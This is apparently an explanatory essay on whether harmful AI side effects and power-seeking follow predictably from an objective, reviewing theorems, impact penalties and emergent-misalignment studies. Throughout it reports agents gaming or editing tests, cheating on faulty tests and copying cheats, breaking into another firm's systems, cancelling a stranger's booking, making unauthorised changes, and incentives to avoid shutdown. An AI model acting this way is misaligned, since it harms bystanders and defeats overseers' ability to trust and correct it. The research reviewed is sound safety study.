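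The second theorem gives the conditions that guarantee such a fall. For every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. The robot then eventually lowers the person's utility below any level we name, whichever algorithm it uses and whichever attributes the score omits. The courier example meets these conditions exactly if we measure $d$ and $q$ on a logarithmic scale.

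Both conditions matter. In the last column of the table, a unit of delivering fully makes up for a lost unit of care, so the value stays at 10. The theorem therefore assumes that people can't be compensated for unlimited losses of one thing with more of another. This is plausible for safety or privacy, but less so for two brands of tea. A floor under the omitted attribute also limits the damage. If a speed limiter kept $q$ at 1 or above, the value would fall no lower than 2.20 under full optimisation, which is still better than at the start. The courier does net harm only once $q$ drops below about 0.53.

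Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split gives 5 of each, totalling 20. If the system is scored only on revenue and engagement, and the other two fall to zero, those two reach about 7.1 each, totalling 14.1. In their simulation, true value rose at first and then dropped for every pair of attributes they tried as the score.

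### Where the theorem stops

The model has only one person, who suffers from the omission and wants to correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this person can do well by repeatedly changing the score to favour whatever currently brings the most benefit for the resources used. This requires that the robot not waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. In the courier example, the firm would reward deliveries up to the second row and then stop.

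Bystanders don't have this remedy. A pedestrian has no say in what the scanner counts, and the firm that decides may never notice what the pedestrian loses. By contrast, the owner of Wiener's bottle factory will find out about the unsold bottles. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*, and Amodei and colleagues regard preventing harmful externalities as the real purpose of research on side effects.

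The theorem also assumes that the robot can always raise its score by taking more. In many coding tasks, the score stops rising once all the tests pass, so the agent then gains nothing by taking more. The vase argument still applies to these tasks, because it requires only that there be a quicker way to pass. But neither argument explains ROME's mining unless the mining helped ROME pass a test.

### How much a safe objective would have to say

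Designers can patch an objective once they know what it leaves out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept this but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They imagine an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both changes only if they had anticipated them.

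Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information the objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above an acceptable value $V^\dagger$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits that the score $\hat r$ carries about the designer's real preferences $r^*$. The number $\varepsilon$ is roughly the expected value of optimising an arbitrary score, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two probabilities are. The bound also depends on $p$, the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome. If $p$ is small, any safe outcome the designer names will probably be out of reach, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

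Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need to include millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are guesses, and other inputs give a much lower minimum. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The proof also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. An extension lets the agent generalise, but only within fixed groups of outcomes. People generalise much more freely. Someone who learns that customers dislike blackouts can guess that they would dislike burst water mains too.

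In this model, an agent that acts at random is safe, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. The paper also proves that an agent can still do some good by optimising an imperfect score if it does so only gently. The first two rows of the courier example show the same thing.

### Penalties for harm that nobody has listed

Some researchers have tried to protect the vase without naming it. One simple idea is to penalise any difference between the present state of the world and its original state. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot penalised this way would resist all change, including changes made by people. A better baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. Penalising the robot's influence can also backfire, since the robot might smash the vase to remove its option of smashing it later.

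*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a puzzle with a box in the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again. A longer route leaves the box movable, but the agent's score doesn't depend on where the box ends up.

*Relative reachability* is a penalty designed for damage of this kind. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$ as

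$$R(x \to y) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount rate. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.73 and an unreachable state scores 0. The agent works out how reachable every state is now and how reachable it would have been had the agent done nothing, and pays for the losses. Breaking the vase is expensive because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

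*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner also helped to develop, looks at what the agent could achieve instead of where it could go. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced the method. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

$$R(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at some other goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $a_0$ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The number $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is, and designers usually scale the sum as well. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that randomly generated goals are good enough. Smashing things or locking doors affects how well an agent can pursue many goals, so it changes $Q_i$ even when the goals are arbitrary. The penalty also applies when the agent's abilities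 grow, so it discourages gathering power as well as breaking vases.

These methods are evidence that the harm is predictable, at least in kind. Their designers had to foresee that a score would leave something out and that an optimiser would damage it, although they didn't know what it would be. They also had to guess what form the damage would take, and they assumed it would change the agent's options. That assumption covers broken vases and boxes stuck in corners. It probably doesn't cover reading a stranger's medical file, which hardly changes the agent's own options, so a designer would have to predict that harm separately in order to penalise it.

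*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a recent extension, adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs to control how often the harm occurs, and derives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This still requires some way to recognise an undesirable outcome.

### Agents that did what they were asked

The argument returned to the news in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. For the Scientific American article *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, whether the agent had run amok. Woodward said no: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

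Liming Zhu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a more ordinary case. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant found that the gym's software displayed limits on advance booking but didn't enforce them, so it booked further ahead than the rules allowed. When the user asked to move up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled someone else's reservation.

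This case involves both routes to harm. The assistant cancelled another customer's booking as a means of freeing a place, and the request included nothing about the harm to that customer, who missed the class. If the assistant chose the cancellation because it worked, the omission explains why nothing counted against it. Zhu says rules such as "don't cancel other people's bookings" help, but nobody can write one for every method a capable agent might find. He also thinks the problem is much easier to spot once you can see the plan. CSIRO is working on ways to combine AI supervisors with human approval for critical steps.

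On this view, a machine can cause harm without malfunctioning. Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that we will put the dangerous objectives into machines ourselves, so we needn't imagine an emergent consciousness that invents its own. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. Such a machine has reason to leave things alone when it doesn't know how much people value them.

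Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) takes the idea further and blames a stock market crash and online radicalisation on "obedient" AI. It says the systems in these cases perfectly executed their programmed objectives, but offers little evidence for that. It also assumes that all current AI systems relentlessly optimise the goals we give them, which is the point in dispute.

### Models that know the unstated rules

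Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks OpenAI's agent went beyond what its task allowed. He told Stokel-Walker that breaking into another firm's systems was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. His remark points to a serious weakness in the argument from omission. The robot with the box had no information about a vase's value. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) said that an agent would have to understand the value of everything around it to avoid side effects, and could still treat this as a distant hope. Today's language models are trained on a vast amount of text about what people value, and will readily explain why you shouldn't cancel a stranger's gym class. Their developers also train them to follow such rules. If the harm came only from what the objective left out, that training should have removed most of it.

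Current models may largely respect limits that users leave unstated. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program checked for any others. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Many of these came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when there were two such emails. On the clear requests, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The test counted breaches of permission, whether or not they hurt anyone. An optimiser that gave no weight to unstated limits might have done much worse, although in many of the tasks it would have gained little by breaking them.

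Defenders can reply that it is possible to know a rule without giving it weight. The courier knows the speed limit but slows down only if pay or conscience provides a reason to. Training gives a model a reason to respect bystanders only where the people or programs grading it detect violations, so respect for bystanders becomes one more attribute that the score measures imperfectly. Marklund and colleagues make a similar point when they apply their theorem to objectives learned from human ratings or based on a written constitution. The runs with ambiguous requests give this reply some support. The researchers had told every model to ask when a request was unclear, but the models went ahead without asking in 38.8% of those runs.

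*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support. In this study, one AI made small, innocent-looking changes to coding tasks until a separate AI agent did some particular damage while completing the task. One task was to append a second file to a first and renumber the lines, using a script that could run more than once. The change added a requirement that the script not append the same content again. The agent met this requirement by emptying the second file. A modern coding model very probably knows that people want to keep their files.

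Chen and colleagues kept the 150 of 1,046 such tasks that AI judges rated highest and gave them to more capable models that had played no part in the search. These models completed 95% of the tasks, and in 58% of all cases they both completed the task and did the expected damage. Because the researchers had selected tasks that cause trouble, the 58% figure doesn't measure how often such damage occurs in ordinary work. It is still impressive as a forecast, because the researchers used what each task left unsaid and what a weaker model had done with it to predict the specific damage a stronger model would do, and they were right more than half the time.

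The reply does weaken the original claim. Wiener and Russell could point to an objective and show what was missing from it. If "missing" now means missing from everything that training rewarded, outsiders can't check, and after any accident a defender can say that something must have been left out. Omission also can't explain one difference in the office-task results. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were given the same requests, tools and instructions, with the same things left unsaid, and reached their goals about equally often, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs. Yet GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Someone who had read only the tasks might have guessed that the ambiguous ones would cause the most trouble, but could not have known that one model would overstep about three times as often as the other.

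## The case that such behaviour is emergent

People who think harmful side effects are emergent, meaning that they can't be derived, expect differences like the one between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 on the office tasks. They think training gives a model habits that the objective only partly determines.

### What reward does to a model

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, made the best-known argument for this view in 2022. *two notions of a goal*, a post on LessWrong, describes it as the claim that reward is not the optimization target. Turner objected that textbooks, which often describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximise a reward signal, confuse what reward does during training with what the trained agent aims at. If trainers reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as spotting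 rubbish and moving toward it. The robot can become very good at tidying without representing or valuing the reward.

The simplest RL method makes the point clearer. After an attempt $\tau$ with score $R(\tau)$, it changes the model's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent took in situation $s_t$, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the pace of training. The sum points in the direction that makes those actions more likely, and the reward determines how far the weights move that way. The policy $\pi_\theta$ takes in situations and puts out actions, so the reward need not be among its inputs. When training ends, $R$ drops out of the process and the habits stay.

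Omohundro and Bostrom start from an agent with a final goal and work out what would serve that goal. If Turner is right, nobody can infer a trained agent's final goal from its reward function, and the agent may not have a single final goal.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that only coincided with the objective during training. The standard example is the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin had always been at the end during training, so the objective did not determine which of the two goals the agent learned. It may have learned to run right because that is easier than learning to recognise a coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar failure in medicine, in which a program for diagnosing pneumonia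 had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

Language models complicate Turner's argument, because they have already been trained on text about rewards and graders before RL begins. Turner has since conceded that RL could therefore strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this in OpenAI's o3 model, using versions saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader (the program that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained other copies on documents in which the two preferences were swapped. They then gave the copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

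Late in the run, copies that had read that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for copies that had read that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's behaviour therefore came to depend much more on what it had read about the grader as training went on. The model was still completing a task rather than collecting reward for nothing, so this is not quite the behaviour Turner denied. The test also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that uses approval to get something else.

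*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. But if both results hold, RL only sometimes makes a model pursue the score, and one has to know the model and the training run to say when.

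### Narrow training with broad effects

The main evidence for the emergent view is an experiment that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned finished language models, which means they trained them further on a specialised set of examples, in this case programming answers with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, as one would expect, but they also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team found the effect by accident, so at least its discoverers had not foreseen it.

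*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicates the effect in GPT-4o, the model where it is best known, and finds more misbehaviour on all six tests. Misbehaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on a general test of alignment. The effect varies a great deal across other models, and the paper cites earlier work that found none in Qwen3-32B. Among the openly available models it tested, those that behaved best at the outset tended to deteriorate most. This may be partly because a model with a better starting score has more room to get worse.

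*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) recounts a variant of the experiment in which Betley and colleagues added an educational context to the requests for insecure code. The models still wrote insecure code at about the same rate, but they no longer became broadly misaligned. The answers that training rewarded were equally insecure in both versions, so an observer could not have derived from those answers alone which model would go on to give malicious advice about other things.

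Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, thinks the behaviour arises because fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's conception of the character it is playing, according to Qureshi's write-up of an interview. A programmer who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's code is probably untrustworthy in other matters, but a teacher who writes the same holes for a class may be trustworthy. Evans thinks the model's conception can change even when every training example looks harmless by itself, because the model combines clues from the examples with what it already knows. If so, developers can't prevent the change by checking each example and removing the bad ones.

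No company sets out to train its products on insecure code, but reward hacking occurs in ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that learning to reward hack in realistic RL can also lead to broader misalignment. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task, and their results are consistent with this. When they gave the openly available model gpt-oss-120b opposite beliefs about its grader, its behaviour shifted in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points on average. In versions that other researchers had trained to reward hack, the shift was 86 points.

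Chance may play a part as well. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The runs differed only in their random numbers and in which of two questions asked for the rating, but no two ended up alike. One model produced statements of loyalty to the Party, another produced strings of hyphenated words, and a third produced claims that its draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it probably exaggerates the role of chance, because the model set its own scores and a small early difference could feed back into the rest of training. A fixed grader would not allow that feedback.

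### What agents learn from each other's work

All of these experiments altered a model's weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) left the weights unchanged and varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a single session of a language model, and most ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that any correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it.

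When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. This result is compatible with harm being predictable, because the sentence told agents how the system would score them and so arguably changed the objective.

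A teammate's cheat in the record does not change the objective, but it had a much larger effect. In one experiment Vaid planted accepted cheats in the record and varied their number:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In a companion experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents had the same problems and the same rule throughout, so the task alone does not explain the jump from the first column to the second or the gap between the models.

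Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and they can also copy the method from the record, where a teammate's cheat is the only visible code that passes. The evidence suggests that both play a part. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a single line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it, 59 still cheated.

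The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent posted one that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% cheated if the record had already marked it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats among the others rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, cheating had carried over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with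 an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

These experiments all used programming problems with one bad test, and nobody outside the task was harmed, so they are only indirect evidence about harm to bystanders. The design is strong for studying how agents come to break rules because random assignment rules out most other explanations.

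### Feedback loops in deployment

A single agent can also change its behaviour without training if it receives feedback on its own work. In *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) studied language models that write Twitter posts, learn how engaging the posts were and then revise them. The models' weights stay fixed, but this cycle optimises the posts for engagement. Over repeated rounds, GPT-4's posts became more engaging and also more toxic, even when the model was told to avoid toxic language. Four agents competing for attention produced the same pattern.

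Pan calls this *in-context reward hacking* and found a second form of it. In a simulated environment with software tools, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received error messages and used them to find another way to finish the task. The more errors they tried to get around, the more unsafe actions they took. Pan recommends evaluating models over more rounds of feedback and with unusual events, partly because a test without errors would have missed this pattern.

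The toxic posts partly support the view that side effects are predictable. The score measured engagement but not politeness, and Russell could have predicted in 2014 what would happen to politeness. But nobody could have worked out from the model's training that there would be any optimisation for engagement, because the feedback loop began only when someone connected the model to its audience. The models are also several generations old. Pan reports that the problem grew worse with model size within the Claude 3 family, but that doesn't settle how current models behave.

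Another part of Pan's dissertation comes closer to testing whether harms can be derived in advance. The Machiavelli benchmark is a set of text adventure games in which agents earn points for reaching goals, while annotations on every scene record deception, injury to others and attempts to gain power. Agents trained to maximise points behaved less morally and were less averse to power than agents that chose at random. This supports the prediction that optimisation brings harm. But the kind of harm differed from game to game, and Pan found it "difficult to anticipate what harms emerge from a given objective and environment." Simple measures, such as prompting a language model to behave ethically, reduced the harm.

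### Seeking power without a reason

Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that models may seek power for reasons other than its usefulness to them, which is the motive most versions of the power-seeking argument assume. Training selects a character for the model to play, and some characters in human writing like to be in charge. RL can also create habits, so an agent that has solved thousands of tasks by gaining wider access to a computer may keep widening its access when the task doesn't require it.

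Taylor combines this with the uneven abilities of current models. They are very good at self-contained problems with a checkable answer, such as breaking into a computer, but much worse at judging whether a step advances a larger plan. A model might therefore carry out dangerous steps successfully as part of a plan that has no chance of working. Humans with such poor judgement are mostly harmless, but only because they usually lack the skill to carry out the dangerous steps.

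If this is right, the danger starts earlier than the standard account implies. A system that seeks power as a means to something else has reason to wait until it can win, but one that seeks power out of habit would do so whether or not it could win. Taylor concludes that developers should focus more on limiting a model's options and less on whether seizing power would make sense for it.

The argument would fit ROME fairly well, since no one has identified anything it could have bought with its coins. But it is still a hypothesis, which Taylor supports with three imagined scenarios. It is also a weaker objection to Omohundro and Bostrom than it may seem, because a forecaster who accepts it still expects AI systems to seek resources and control, though from habit or character as well as from calculation. The two accounts differ mainly on whether AI systems would do so when the attempt could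 achieve nothing.

### Explained soon afterwards

Defenders of predictability have a good answer to much of this. Nearly every effect that looked mysterious when it was discovered had an explanation within a year or two, and often a partial remedy. By July 2025, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had attributed the insecure-code result to fine-tuning that wears away the internal structures on which a model's good behaviour depends. Before the experiments began, Vaid predicted from research on human conformity that acceptance would drive copying, and registered a prediction for each hypothesis.

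Li and colleagues go furthest, with a method for predicting where emergent misalignment will show up before the harmful training takes place. They gave the original, unspoiled model 822 ordinary prompts and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. For each prompt $x$ with activations $h(x)$ they then calculated the distance from the average $c$ of the activations for the training examples:

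$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot c}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

After fine-tuning, another model graded how evil the answers were. The closer a prompt was to the training examples, the more evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, the correlation for the same models was only −0.07.

This result is impressive but has some weaknesses. Li and colleagues report the correlation from whichever layer of the network gave the best one, although they show that many other layers give a similar pattern. The grading model's scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6. The distance ranks prompts from more to less dangerous, but it doesn't show how often a model will misbehave.

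The work also casts doubt on Evans's explanation. When Li and colleagues simply instructed a model to play an evil character, its answers were no worse on prompts close to the training data than on distant ones. A fine-tuned model is therefore unlikely to have switched completely to an evil character, though it might adopt one more readily when a prompt resembles its training. Changing the format of the examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the same content cut the broad misbehaviour by about half on average.

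The remedies work in part. In *inoculation prompting*, trainers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each bad example. The instruction is meant to account for the bad behaviour, so that training changes the model's behaviour less when the instruction is absent. This greatly improves results on the usual tests, and Højmark and colleagues count it as a partial remedy for the effects of reward hacking too. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight versions of GPT-4.1 trained this way, in which the misbehaviour came back under system prompts as innocent as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The models trained with an educational context also occasionally misbehave when a prompt mentions teaching a class on cybersecurity.

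Some of the effects were also less robust than first reported. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that measured rates of misalignment depend on a few questions and on the choice of judge, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers then noticed that the good and bad examples differed in length. When they matched the lengths, the rapid effect disappeared, and they could make the same model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

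Given this record, such behaviour can hardly be called "emergent" in the sense of *unforeseen*. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on insecure code today should not be surprised if the model behaves badly in other contexts. The behaviour is still emergent in the sense of *unprogrammed*, but that sense was never very informative.

The case for emergence is stronger in the third sense, *not derivable from the objective*, because none of the successful explanations relies on the objective alone. Li and colleagues need the training examples and the original model's internals. Inoculation works by changing a line of framing while keeping the answers the same. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the outcome depended on the length of the answers, which a description of the model's purpose would not include. Researchers have barely begun to measure such influences during RL. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science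 of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December, offers a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

Defenders of the theory can respond by counting the examples, their format and the surrounding prompts as part of the objective. This would improve their forecasts, but they would have to give up the claim that made the theory so powerful, that we should expect trouble from almost any objective. Developers could make the improved forecasts because they have the training data and the original model, but a customer who knows only what the system is supposed to do could not.

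## The case that the theory predicts too little

The claim that almost any objective leads to trouble is about goals in general, so critics can examine it without training a model. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if we knew nothing about what it wanted. Gallow assumes that advanced AI will have desires and that, unless its designers take care, those desires will amount to a random draw from all possible ones. Gallow doubts both assumptions, partly because a system trained for a task is probably more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary, but accepts them because the thesis of instrumental convergence should hold if they are true.

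### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence conflates the claim that having things like money and technology would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Only the second claim predicts behaviour, but most of the arguments support the first. People who write that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources could mean either.

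A common reply is that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the drawbacks wouldn't deter it. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because an agent that can earn in an hour what takes a person a year gives up less of whatever else it could have done with the time.

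### An agent with random desires

Gallow calls the imaginary agent Sia. A *world* is a way that everything might turn out, and $D(W)$ is a number for how well world $W$ satisfies Sia's desires. If $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $W$ comes about when Sia does $A$, the expected utility of $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$$

and Sia does whatever has the highest expected utility. To represent our ignorance, Gallow draws $D(W)$ at random for each world. The draws all have the same average, are as likely to fall above it as below it by any given amount, and are independent of each other. A world usually includes a record of what Sia did, so she may care about how she gets something as well as about getting it.

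Desires that don't lead to power-seeking are easy to think of. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her own mind first would delay her. Bostrom claimed only that agents would *probably* pursue the convergent goals, so such examples don't refute him. The question is how often random desires would give an agent reason to pursue those goals.

If Sia has two possible acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to choose either, because the difference between their expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the consequences are. Sia is therefore exactly as likely to rob a bank as to leave it alone. With more alternatives, an act with fixed consequences is still never more likely than not. Sia chooses it only if its expected utility is higher than that of every alternative, and it is higher than that of any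 one alternative only half the time.

A 50% chance that Sia robs a bank is not reassuring. Gallow also proves that, if there are $n$ acts to choose from and Sia can care about which one she performs, each has a probability of at least $1/2^{\,n-1}$. With three acts, that minimum is 25%, even for an act that would be catastrophic. However, the same minimum applies to harmless acts, such as dancing the Macarena, and it changes if we divide Sia's options into acts differently. The result therefore only removes a reason for thinking that robbery is more likely than anything else, and gives us no reason to trust Sia.

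### Three biases

Sia's choices are not completely unpredictable, though. Gallow finds three biases.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that the draws come from one normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Our uncertainty about the expected utility of $A$ then has standard deviation

$$\sigma\,\lVert P_A\rVert = \sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

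The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is $\sigma$ if the act has one certain outcome, and $\sigma/2$ if it is a gamble with four equally likely outcomes, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. If Sia can choose between one certain act and two such gambles, she picks the certain act about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30%.

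This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list. An agent that enhances its own intelligence can't easily foresee what it will then decide to do, so enhancement probably leaves more to chance. If Sia is novel and disruptive, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

Sia is also biased towards acts that leave her more choices later. If she is offered a different prize each day for five days and the game ends when she takes one, she waits on the first day 80% of the time. She waits for the same reason that the hub was usually the courier's best choice.

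But keeping choices open can mean risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either stop or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and that she faces the same choice again each time she survives. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with playing. If Sia is equally likely to adopt each plan, she has a 91% chance of playing the first round. Someone who played all ten rounds would have a 16% chance of surviving.

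The last bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them so that she will choose $a$. Keeping them allows two outcomes, and changing them allows one. If each of the three is equally likely to be the one she prefers, she keeps her desires two times out of three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although other decisions could turn out differently.

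Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. Even where a bias exists, an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. A person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

### How much survives

Defenders of the thesis can reply that money and processors are useful mainly because they allow more choices later, so the second bias covers much of what Bostrom meant by resources. Gallow accepts that the two may overlap in particular decisions. The amount of overlap varies, so a forecaster would have to establish it for each case.

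The assumption of independent draws is a bigger weakness. Someone who wants to win chess games values a world with 1,001 wins much as they value a world with 1,000. Sia's desires about each world are drawn independently, so they almost never form a goal like winning chess games or passing tests. Gallow's result is a good answer to anyone who reasons from the space of all possible minds, but it applies much less to the objectives that companies set, which usually reward more of something.

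Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, does not use random goals and instead builds on Omohundro's point that an agent gets less done if someone switches it off. An agent that treats its goal as settled, and sees no benefit in being corrected, therefore has some reason to make human intervention less likely. Clark admits that Gallow's criticism still has force, because "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." If every way of avoiding intervention would hinder the agent's goal more than help it, the agent would have this incentive but not act on it.

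Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Gallow's and Bostrom's. It accepts the thesis but finds that we often can't rank an agent's options by power. For example, a thousand processors may be more useful than the password to a hospital's records for one purpose and less useful for another. Absolute power would include both, so the paper defends the thesis for that extreme case but largely gives it up as a way to forecast what today's agents will do.

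### How much power an agent would take

Like Gallow, Thorstad distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is Thorstad's name for the stronger claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue something like power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

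Even if power is useful to an AI, its values would have to be very badly wrong to lead to catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad accepts that training often produces the wrong goal. For example, one agent was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. But Thorstad thinks such examples involve systems too simple to understand what people want. He contrasts them with GPT-4o, which was told that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and still refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

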